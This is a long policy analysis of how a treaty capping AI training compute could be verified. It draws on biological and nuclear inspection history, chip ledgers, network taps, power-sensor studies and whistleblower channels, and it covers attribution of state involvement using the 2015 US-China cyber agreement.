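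In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in a joint statement to allow visits to "any non-military biological site at any time". Visitors could take samples, interview staff and record what they saw, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. Western teams went to Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams made their return visits in early 1994. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer. The US Army had built one of them, in Indiana, during the Second World War to make biological weapons, and Pfizer took it over afterwards to make antibiotics. The statement was not a treaty and Congress had passed no law to carry it out, so the government needed Pfizer's cooperation.

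The visits seem to have made the American drug industry more opposed to routine inspections. Russian officials walked through private American factories, but Western officials never got into Russia's military biological laboratories, and the process broke down over that question in the mid-1990s. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if inspectors could enter X's data centre but not A's military ones, because A could move the training run to a military site.

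### Commercial secrecy and the failed protocol of 2001

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to verify compliance with it. The draft provided for compulsory declarations, visits to randomly chosen facilities and investigations of suspicious ones, with managed access throughout. On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected it, saying that it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" and would not catch cheats.

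Wasil and colleagues attribute the US rejection of the text to concern about proprietary information. That was certainly one reason, since drug companies had lobbied hard for tighter limits on visits, but European governments also had large drug companies and were willing to accept the text. The US government also had its own secrets. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, including one to build and test a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. A government that wants to keep inspectors away from its own work can cite its companies' trade secrets instead.

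Inspection was also technically difficult, because a drug company may spend years developing a strain of microbe, and an inspector with a swab could carry away enough to grow it elsewhere. Inspectors also cannot rely on comparing the amounts of material entering and leaving a site, because a weapons programme can start from a single vial. Members were still discussing compliance and verification in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

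### Two hours' notice at uranium plants

Nuclear inspectors found a better compromise for commercial centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can make bomb material if its owner rearranges the pipes between the machines, so inspectors wanted to see the centrifuge halls. The owners wanted to keep them out because the centrifuge designs were valuable and could help others make bomb material. A.Q. Khan had taken Dutch designs to Pakistan in the 1970s.

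From 1980 to 1983, six countries or groups of countries that used or were developing gas centrifuges to enrich uranium worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency and its European counterpart on how to inspect the plants. Their Hexapartite Safeguards Project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access", after considering keeping inspectors outside the centrifuge halls and measuring only what went in and out. Inspectors could arrive without warning, roughly four to twelve times a year depending on the plant's size, and the operator had to let them into the hall within two hours. The inspectors followed agreed routes and looked for changes in pipes, valves and equipment, but did not see inside the centrifuges.

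The two-hour delay is well chosen because it is long enough to cover a sensitive component but much too short to rebuild the pipework. The right notice period for any inspection depends on how long it takes to hide a violation, and five days at an ordinary chemical plant looks long by that standard.

The countries that agreed to these centrifuge plant inspections were mostly close allies who already wanted to keep centrifuge designs from spreading, so agreement was easier for them than it would be for the United States and China. The arrangement also covers only declared plants. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002.

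### What an AI developer would need to protect

An inspector checking a limit of 10^26 operations needs to know how many chips X has, how long they ran and what share of that time went to each job. The inspector does not need to read the model's weights, the code or the customers' data, which are X's most valuable secrets.

Model weights resemble the drug company's microbe, because anyone who copies them has the whole product. At two bytes per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up about four terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors should therefore never connect their own devices to X's systems. OPCW inspectors already leave company staff to operate plant equipment, and X's engineers could likewise run the tests while inspectors watched. As with centrifuge designs, a leak would harm more than X's profits, because it could give anyone a dangerous model.

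An important training method might take only a few lines of code, which an inspector could memorize. The firm could hide the code and show only each computing job's size, start time and chip use. Inspectors could then choose a few jobs at random for a closer look, which is random selective access applied to a computer log.

X may have a legal duty to keep its customers' conversations private, and inspectors need only the total computing that customers used. But if managed access lets X withhold the records of any job it labels "customer service", X could hide a training run under that label.

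A version of the mass balance would help. Inspectors could multiply the number of chips by the hours in the year and ask X to account for all the chip-hours. The Firm X run would take about 70 million chip-hours. If X owned a million H100s, the run would be only 0.8% of its yearly total, so the accounts would have to be accurate to better than 1% to reveal it. For a company with 200,000 chips, the run would be 4% of the total and much harder to hide.

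The centrifuge rule only partly suits AI chips. A surprise visit would work well for counting them, because X cannot move 100,000 chips in two hours. But X could stop a job and delete its records in minutes, so to learn what the chips had been doing, inspectors would need records that X could not change afterwards. Getting those records depends more on technical monitoring than on access to the building.

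### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari make the most direct proposal of 2026 in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They used a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, and recommend a new organization that would work with industry the way the OPCW does. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud use, send inspectors to investigate anomalies, and routinely visit the most important sites.

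Andersson Sundén and colleagues' best idea is an automatic challenge inspection, triggered by an unusual pattern of computing so that no government would have to make an accusation. They argue that states do not request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector, which fits the case of Syria. Someone would still have to set the threshold for an inspection, and a state subject to inspection would have every reason to want it high. A hidden site that sends no data might not trigger an inspection at all.

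They consider inspections between two governments insufficient for AI, but bilateral treaties in their database relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, so the treaty between A and B would probably do the same. Such inspections have included a private plant. Under a 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah owned by the company Hercules, while American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. Dario Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies is similar, except that his evaluators would not come from a rival power. X would be far more worried about B's engineers than about an international civil servant.

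Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, makes a narrower proposal. AI companies already test whether their models could help someone make chemical weapons, but the OPCW cannot make them share the results. Sofi wants the law to require companies to submit these tests to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. This would be easier to agree on than inspections and would reveal what a finished model can do, but it would not reveal a secret training run.

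Staffing the inspections would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors $1 million each would cost about as much as renting the chips for one 10^26 FLOP training run, which governments could afford if they thought the treaty mattered. It would be harder to stop inspectors from leaving to work for the companies they had inspected.

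The more serious objection is that AI may change too fast for inspection rules to keep up. The 1997 chemical inspection rules still mostly work because chemical weapons have changed little, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Even the chemical rules have been slow to adapt when they needed to. After the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury in March 2018, it took until June 2020 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change ever made to the schedules, and AI could go through at least one full cycle in that time.

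The objection is strong against rules about how to test a model but much weaker against rights of access, because a right to enter a data centre, count its chips, read its records and question its staff does not depend on how the models work. A and B could put those rights in the treaty and leave the tests to a technical annex that a joint committee could revise every few months. The committee would also need the power to lower the computing limit, because as training methods improve, X could build an equally capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations without breaking any rule.

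## How computing in company data centres could be checked

B needs to count the chips in Firm X's data centre, but it also needs reliable records of what those chips compute and some assurance that X has no other chips. Engineers have designed ways to provide the records and the assurance, and in 2026 they began testing a few of them on real hardware. These tools are not yet ready for a treaty, although B could check a good deal without them if A and X granted enough access.

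### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate declared computing, the use of AI chips that a party has reported, from undeclared computing, the use that it has not. B would need to check two things about each:

- **Declared work was what X reported.** If X says its chips spent March answering customers' questions with a particular model, B wants evidence that this model produced the answers.
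- **Declared work obeyed the rules.** If the treaty requires outside tests, B wants to know that the evaluators tested the real model.
- **Known data centres did nothing else.** The reported work has to account for the time of all the chips there.
- **No hidden chips did the work instead.** They could be in a secret data centre or scattered among many small ones.

X could therefore hide a forbidden run by falsifying an entry in its reports, leaving a gap in them, or using chips that never appear in them. Any one of these would be enough, so B has to check for all three.

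Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors that measure power use and the like. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

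### A ledger for 40,000 chips

The simplest way to organize the evidence is a ledger, a fuller version of the mass balance for chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "compute accounting". The operator has to account for enough chip time to show that too little is left for a violation.

A proposal on exported chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), gives a formula that cloud companies could use to work out each customer's computing:

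*operations = peak speed × utilization × seconds of use × number of chips*

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilization performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. The forbidden run of 10^26 operations would need about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips for about 96 days.

Suppose one of X's sites has 40,000 of these chips. Over 100 days they provide 4 million chip-days, and X hands over this invented ledger:

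| Entry | Chip-days | How B could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' requests | 1.8 million | Re-run a random sample |
| Training runs below the limit | 0.9 million | Re-run random stretches of the training |
| Idle or under repair | 0.3 million | Compare with power measurements |
| Unaccounted for | 1.0 million | |
| **Total** | **4.0 million** | Count the chips |

The missing million chip-days would allow about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than a third of the forbidden run. If X owned only this site, B could tolerate poor bookkeeping. But X could hide the whole run in the gaps at three such sites, so B has to add up the gaps at all of X's sites.

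The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. Many AI chips run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers. If X could train its model that way at the same utilization, the gap at each site would allow about 6.9 × 10^25 operations, and two sites would be enough. B should therefore convert unexplained chip time at the best rate X could plausibly achieve, rather than the average rate in X's declared work. Baker and colleagues list estimating that best rate as an unsolved research problem.

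The treaty also has to define which computing counts toward the total. In reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Generating the answers uses a lot of computing and looks much like serving customers. If the treaty counts only the computing that directly updates the model, X could do a great deal of training without approaching 10^26.

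Much of the raw data for a ledger already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that cloud companies record chip-hours, power draw and network use for commercial reasons. But these records belong to the companies B is trying to check, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that, in general, self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. The technical layers are ways of making the ledger hard to falsify.

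### Security features inside the chips

The most direct evidence of a chip's work comes from the chip itself. Some leading AI chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing, which protects data while the chip is using it and can produce a signed statement of what software is running. With further development, chips could keep a signed log of their work for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think this layer of verification could eventually have the smallest margin of error.

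Both sides have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip. China would have to trust American designs, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, after American legislators had proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. It is hard to settle such a dispute by examining the chip, because a capable state has several ways to tamper with a design or a factory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single checking technique gives enough assurance against such an adversary. Even if a check did find a flaw built into the hardware, nobody could patch it.

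X would also have physical possession of the chips. If its engineers or A's intelligence service extracted the secret key a chip uses to sign its log, they could sign false logs. Companies might have to replace insecure chips, so this layer is a poor choice for a treaty that has to work soon.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. It can be added to a data centre whose chips nobody trusts, and its two versions cover different cables.

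Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping the cables between a data centre and the outside world. Their design works roughly as follows:

1. All data entering or leaving the site passes through a gateway device.
2. The device computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. B receives the hashes and X keeps the data.
3. B later picks some hashes at random, and X has to supply the matching data to a secure facility.
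4. The facility checks that the data fit the hashes and repeats the computing to see whether the declared model really produced them.

B never sees the data. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass with no software, sends X a copy of everything that goes to B. B relies on some parts of the device to behave correctly and X relies on others, but there is no processor that both must trust. This seems a real improvement on relying on the chips, because a rival government is more likely to accept a piece of glass it can inspect than a processor with billions of transistors.

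However, the design does not detect a secret training run, which limits its use for the treaty between A and B. It only makes it hard to get the results out of the building without leaving evidence. X could not easily copy the finished model to another site, and if it used the model where it was, the answers would pass through the tap and might fail a later check. That would remove much of the reason for the run, but A could already have broken its promise that no such run would start, and B might not find out for months.

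Taps on the cables *between* chips would reveal more, because they would record the training traffic itself. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions need newly designed hardware next to the chips. Both kinds of tap also need people or cameras to make sure no cable bypasses them.

A cruder but possibly easier way to use the network is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. They could still send text to customers, but they could not efficiently share the updates that a large training run requires. This probably needs only minor changes to existing technology, and nobody has to read X's code. The limit would also cripple legitimate training, so it suits chips that X says it uses only for customers. It would become less reliable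 if researchers found ways to train large models with less communication.

### Power sensors

A chip's pattern of power use depends on the work it is doing. During training, a model processes data, computes how its parameters should change and then updates them. The update causes a brief, recognizable dip in the current that does not occur when a model answers questions. Chips already report their own power use, but through software that X controls, so B would want a separate sensor.

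Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Software trained on these recordings distinguished AI training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

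The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training. When the software was given examples of three disguises, it detected the fourth at least 99% of the time in three of the four tests. In the hardest test it detected between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, and adding a rule that checked for the update step raised this to at least 98%. These results are good, but the researchers invented the disguises themselves, and a government with years to prepare would probably invent better ones.

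In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so the method doesn't require predicting the disguises. In one test, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The weak point of this method is the recording of permitted work, which someone has to make on X's own chips. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor usually raises so many false alarms that B notices. If X corrupts the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training. B can test the monitor on known training, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every kind of corruption. B would therefore need close control of the recording session, which is more intrusive than clipping a sensor to a cable.

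The two studies are not fully independent. Each used a single H200 hosted by the same engineering company, and Kimpson adapted measurements from Gargiulo and Kulp. Kimpson's test model had 168 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of the number in the largest Chinese models.

False alarms would also multiply at a real site. If each of 40,000 chips produced one every 8.8 hours, B would receive about 4,500 an hour. B could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips changing their behaviour together, since a run this large needs that many. That ought to help, but neither study tested this approach on a cluster.

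Disguising training slows it, which helps B. The slowdown in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests was between 28% and 69%. At those rates, the forbidden run would need between 4 million and 9.4 million chip-days instead of 2.9 million, so X would have to falsify a much larger part of its ledger to avoid the sensors.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Sensors can show that a chip was probably serving customers, but not which model it was running or whether a declared training run used the declared data. A verifier can check these details by repeating part of the computation and comparing the results.

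B would need to repeat only a small part of X's computing. If X had a million chips, the forbidden run would take up 0.8% of their time over a year. If X spread the run through the ledger under false descriptions, and B chose 400 pieces of chip time at random, B would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one false entry. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that B would need about 3,200 samples to have the same chance of catching a lie covering 0.1% of the records.

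This arithmetic holds only if re-running a false entry always exposes it, which is not guaranteed. The same AI computation can give slightly different results each time it is run, so the comparison has to allow small differences, and X might exploit that allowance. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of recognizing code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. Sampling also cannot find work that X left out of the ledger, so the power sensors have to detect it.

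Re-running also needs X's model, code and data, which X will not send to a rival state. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes doing the re-running in a mutually verified data centre. Both sides would check its hardware and software, and it could stand on neutral ground. X would put its material into the data centre, and B would receive only an agreed answer, such as "the results match". Lawfare describes the general principle as running agreed code on private data so that the other side can trust the result without seeing the data.

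Building a computer that two rival intelligence services both trust would be hard, but much easier than making every AI chip trustworthy, because the computer could sit in a small facility that both sides could guard. An alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was carried out correctly and reveals nothing else about it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note that recent analyses describe such proofs as promising but impractical for frontier models.

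These checks do not have to be perfect. The design paper *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sensibly asks that any evasion be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. A treaty with a numerical limit makes "too small" fairly easy to define. B can accept many small false entries in the ledger if the computation they hide cannot add up to 10^26 operations.

### Chips that are missing from the ledger

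A perfect ledger is useless if X has another 30,000 chips elsewhere. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought more than 20 times that much computing into China by the end of 2025.

B could look for hidden data centres by satellite or by their electricity use, but ordinary cloud services and scientific computing also use a lot of power. X might also spread the run over several sites. Six sites with 5,000 chips each would provide the necessary 30,000, and each would be much less conspicuous than a single large site.

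Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so governments could record the chips there and follow them to declared sites. Inspectors could then count them and install cameras to check that they stay there. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their report, inspectors could begin this work almost immediately. A more ambitious method estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to reply to servers in known places, but someone who stole the chip's secret key could fake the replies.

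Tracking works much better for new chips than for those already sold. The first count would depend on sales records, the companies' own reports and whatever governments knew about smuggling, so B should expect it to be wrong. If A could make chips on its territory, B would also want inspectors at those factories. Uncertainty about the count should shrink as old chips wear out or become too slow to be worth hiding, but for the first few years it would probably be a bigger weakness than anything in the ledger.

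### How soon the tools could be ready

Harack and colleagues deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions, to see whether verification would survive them:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites matter too.
- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
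- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

All four would hurt B. The first weakens any rule that covers only large sites, the second means the 10^26 limit will need lowering, and the other two mean A may refuse to open the buildings that worry B most. Harack and colleagues still concluded that states could verify rules on computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort, but not with what existed in 2025. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

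American, Chinese and other researchers published a more cautious paper on 24 November 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For the treaty between A and B, oversight would roughly mean inspections and audits, proof would mean showing that a particular claim about a computation is true, and infrastructure would mean devices built into or attached to the data centre. The paper describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for further research, testing, and discussions with authorities and companies.

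It also raises the question of how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. Trust matters because Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a sensor that only American engineers had designed and tested, however well it worked. Joint work on a sensor or a tap would not require either government to accept a limit on training, so it could begin well before a treaty.

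Some practical work is under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilots from mid-2026:

- Amodo, the engineering company that hosted the H200 for both power studies, is combining network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s.
- Lucid Computing, a startup, is operating a testbed with H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

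The second arrangement is particularly valuable because the people who built the equipment do not decide how hard the test is. But a rack holds a few dozen chips at most, while Firm X's run would use 30,000.

The field is also small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a small group of engineers building these tools, and just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a specialist meeting in May (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

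People who want an agreement disagree about whether it has to wait for this work. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David, a blogger who disclaims expertise, argued that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed shut, and that better tools would let them reopen. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that if inspectors worked beside company staff, questioned them and examined the hardware, an unapproved run would be about as hard to hide as an aircraft taking off in front of a control tower.

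Both could be right, because they assume different amounts of access. Scher and Thiergart explicitly say that more access can often replace missing technology. Resident inspectors at every large declared site would probably notice a run that occupied 30,000 chips for three months, but they would be much less useful against a run at scattered or secret sites. A private company with valuable secrets will also resist that kind of access most. The technology matters mainly because it could let X and A agree to something less intrusive.

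### What changes when a company owns the chips

Most verification designs assume two actors, a "prover" who operates the computers and a "verifier" who checks them. Verifying the treaty between A and B involves three, because A and X may have different interests. If a ministry ordered the run (variant 1), A will help X deceive B. If A's officials do not know about the run (variant 4), X is deceiving both governments, and A needs the sensors almost as much as B does.

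B therefore cannot simply rely on devices that A's regulator installs for its own purposes, because devices that would work well in variant 4 might be worthless in variant 1. B must be able to inspect the devices and receive their output directly.

**Consent.** A government can agree to sensors in its own laboratory without asking anybody. For a private site, it may need the agreement of the building's owner, the cloud company that operates the chips and the developer that rents them, or a law that overrides their refusal. The chipmaker may also object if a device interferes with its product or warranty. Customers have a legitimate interest because one natural place for Cankaya and colleagues' tap is where the site has already decrypted customers' messages. A would have to change its privacy law or contracts to permit storing those messages, even though B would see only hashes.

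The cost of sensors is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If they cost $500 per chip, equipping a site with 40,000 chips would cost $20 million, compared with over $800 million for the chips themselves. X might care more about the time lost during installation and about storing years of data in case B asks for it. If A makes companies pay, a small developer will find this harder than Google will. Whoever pays, X should not own the sensors or choose the supplier, because the method depends on X being unable to tamper with them.

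**Rented chips.** If X owns no data centre, cloud companies could supply the ledger, because they know how many chips X rented and for how long. They have less reason to lie than X does, although some are large investors in the developers they serve. If X splits its computing among several cloud companies, each sees only part of it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the companies would probably need to share information to catch a customer who does this. It proposes reports to the US Commerce Department twice a year, which is too infrequent for this treaty because X could start and finish the forbidden run between two reports. Monthly or continuous reports would serve B better.

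**Foreign data centres.** If X rents chips in a third country, A can give orders to X but usually not to the owner of the data centre. The United States can make reporting a condition of exporting advanced chips to a foreign cloud company, but China could do the same only where companies use Chinese chips. In either case the reports would go to the exporting government, so the treaty would have to give the other side a right to see them. A simpler rule would forbid developers in A and B from doing large training runs in any country that had not accepted the same devices.

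**Who makes the declaration.** Chemical companies report to their government, which then reports to the inspectorate. Using the same order for computing would make it harder for A to deny responsibility for a false declaration. If X sent a false ledger straight to B, A could say that X had lied. If A submits the ledger itself, the treaty can make A responsible for its accuracy. A then has a reason to check X's figures before signing, perhaps with its own power sensors.

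Officials could alter the figures in a state declaration to protect a run they had ordered. To guard against this, the treaty could require A to sign the totals every month and have devices at the site send hashes of the underlying records to B automatically. B would receive the hashes before A or X knew which ones it would later ask about, so neither A nor X could rewrite the records without creating a mismatch.

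## How to prove that a government steered a company

Tamper-proof records may prove that a forbidden training run took place in Firm X's data centre, but they cannot show whether A's government was behind it. The chips do the same calculations in all four variants, whether a ministry ordered the run or nobody in the government knew about it. B therefore needs other evidence to prove the government's involvement.

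Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for cyberattacks in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. They ask which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and they stress that answering one question does not settle the others. One of their examples is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. They consider the technical evidence of its origin strong, but no record of who authorized it is public.

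The treaty between A and B does not make A responsible for every run on its territory, so B must prove that the run took place and also needs evidence that A's government steered the company.

### What each variant would leave behind

| Variant | Who would know about the government's part | Likely traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A ministry ordered the run | A few officials and X's top executives | An order or a note of a meeting, then progress reports |
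| 2. Officials hinted and helped | The people in those conversations; suppliers would know about the help but not its purpose | Contracts, permits and power allocations; perhaps messages about what they were for |
| 3. Officials knew and did nothing | Everyone who received the information | Dated briefings and emails |
| 4. Officials did not know | Nobody | None, or a warning that nobody read |

Variant 4 is awkward because B has nothing to find. Only A could show that its officials were ignorant, and it would have to open its files to a rival to do so.

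### Whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three of them (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence) rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as maintenance workers and suppliers' staff.

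A whistleblower in country A has to worry about the government as well as the employer. Encrypted messages offer little protection to someone whose computer is compromised or who is under video surveillance. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the verifier guard a building near the company's offices, and that the company regularly send relevant employees there. If all of them have to go and stay equally long, their visits don't reveal who is a whistleblower.

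Employees could use a supervised computer to read the company's declarations about their work, with the screen hidden from both the company's representative and the verifier's. They could then tell the verifier in private whether the declarations were true. An engineer who had never heard of a secret run might still notice that the company had misreported how its chips were used.

The company might send impostors or leave out the people who know most. The verifier could check the visitors' identities against published papers and social media, and test whether they know what their jobs require. Baker and colleagues also suggest offering whistleblowers money and asylum. Rewards could attract false accusations, so the verifier should pay only after confirming a claim independently. Asylum would do little for relatives who stayed behind, and an employee whose passport the company holds may not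 be able to leave the country.

Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart think they are "likely to be effective". Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear, because a violator could use a small, loyal and closely watched team. AI may also make such teams smaller by taking over engineering work.

The optimists have a reasonable case about the run itself, since hundreds of people might notice something. But perhaps only a dozen would know that the government ordered it, and some of them would be officials, whom A is unlikely to let a rival power interview in private. B's best hope of proving the order may be X's executives, who have a good reason to keep proof that a minister asked for the run if they think A might one day blame them for it.

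### Interviews and intercepted messages

Interviews can catch people who do not intend to reveal anything, because X and A would have to agree on a story and tell it consistently, which is harder than forging a document. Malik and colleagues make this argument about parliamentary oversight of cyber weapons, where a false written report is easy to produce but repeated questioning may expose it. They know of no direct test of it in that setting.

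The questions need to be narrow, because X will not let B's inspectors ask how its models work. The most useful questions would be about who chose the run's start date and size, who received progress reports, and who could have stopped it. The answers would help show whether officials controlled the run or only supported the company.

An intercepted message could prove that a government had steered a company, even if no one cooperated. At the UN Security Council in September 1983, American diplomats played recordings of a Soviet fighter pilot shooting down a Korean airliner. The Soviet government admitted for the first time that day that it had shot the plane down. But the recordings also showed Moscow how well Japan could listen to Soviet air defences.

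Intelligence is also hard for anyone else to check. B could invent or misread a message, and A would accuse it of doing so. Intelligence may be more useful for deciding where to inspect. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than discovering them itself.

### Money, electricity and procurement

Financial records are easier to show to others. Baker and colleagues list audits and suppliers' documents as supplementary evidence, because a company can forge its books. Forgery becomes riskier if the accountants are allowed to talk to a verifier, or if the power company and the chip supplier keep their own copies.

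However, these records mostly show support, which both the United States and China give openly, and under the effective control test support is not enough. B should look for signs that the help was for this run in particular:

- The help matched the run in size and timing, such as 30,000 chips for 100 days.
- X got it on terms that other companies could not get.
- The contract specified a model that X could not have built within the limit.
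- Payments depended on progress, so officials had to follow the work.

The contract term would be the strongest evidence that the government steered X, because it comes close to an instruction. A tax break for every data centre in the country would be almost no evidence of steering, even if X could not have trained the model without it.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The United States and China have already made a promise that depended on what a government knew. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The full wording, which Conventus Law (2015) quotes, covers only theft intended to give companies or industries a competitive advantage, so spying on armies and governments remained acceptable.

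The word "support" made the promise broader than the treaty between A and B, which does not mention helping a company, but "knowingly" made a breach harder to prove. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama reported Xi saying that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, but wanted Xi to show that the state did not sponsor theft and that it took private theft seriously once it learned of it.

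The two governments also made a promise that was easier to check, because establishing that a request went unanswered doesn't require spying. They agreed to cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrime and to mitigate malicious activity "emanating from their territory", according to the White House text in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* describes a twice-yearly dialogue to review how promptly and how well each side answered.

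If A had promised B not to "conduct or knowingly support" a forbidden run, the promise would cover variants 1 and 2. It would probably not cover variant 3, because knowing about a run is not the same as supporting it.

### FireEye's count of intrusions

The best public test of the 2015 promise came nine months later from FireEye, a private American security firm. *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviews the activity of 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counts 262 times these groups had broken into a victim's network since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries and territories.

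Chinese economic cyber-espionage in the U.S. fell sharply. According to a news report reposted by China Watch Canada (2016), there were more than 60 intrusions in February 2013 and a handful in April 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports a 90% drop in two years.

FireEye's data came from its investigations, its monitoring service and its products, so the count depended on who its customers were and what its analysts noticed. The analysts inferred a group's location from a combination of clues, such as working hours, language settings and choice of targets, and never had a single conclusive piece of evidence.

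The timing is the main problem for anyone who credits the promise. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi spoke. There was a further drop in the months before Xi's visit, but FireEye thought the hackers might have been avoiding bad publicity during it. Several other explanations fit the numbers:

- **American pressure.** In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, and in 2015 the White House threatened sanctions.
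- **Exposure.** A 2013 report by Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, had publicly identified one army unit.
- **Reforms in China.** Xi was centralizing military hacking and punishing officers who used state resources for their own purposes.
- **New targets.** Reuters reported that Chinese groups were spying more on Russia, Japan and South Korea, among others.
- **Better hiding.** Quieter hackers would also have lowered the count, since FireEye could include only the break-ins it found.

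The hacking also continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group had collected files on navigational software at an American technology firm, probably to steal them. This would have been allowed if the files were for the army, but not if they were for a Chinese competitor. FireEye acknowledged that it could not tell which was the case without knowing how the data would be used.

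In June 2016 an American official said the government was "still doing an assessment" of whether China was keeping its 2015 promise. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men who worked for a company in Tianjin, alleging that they had hacked technology firms in association with the local bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. American officials called the hacking a breach of the promise, and China's foreign ministry accused them of fabricating facts. The men never stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

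FireEye's count is encouraging for the first of B's two questions, because it shows that a private firm could measure a change in behaviour from outside. It is much less helpful for the second, because FireEye doubted that the state directed all 72 groups to the same degree and suspected that they included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals.

### The i-Soon leak

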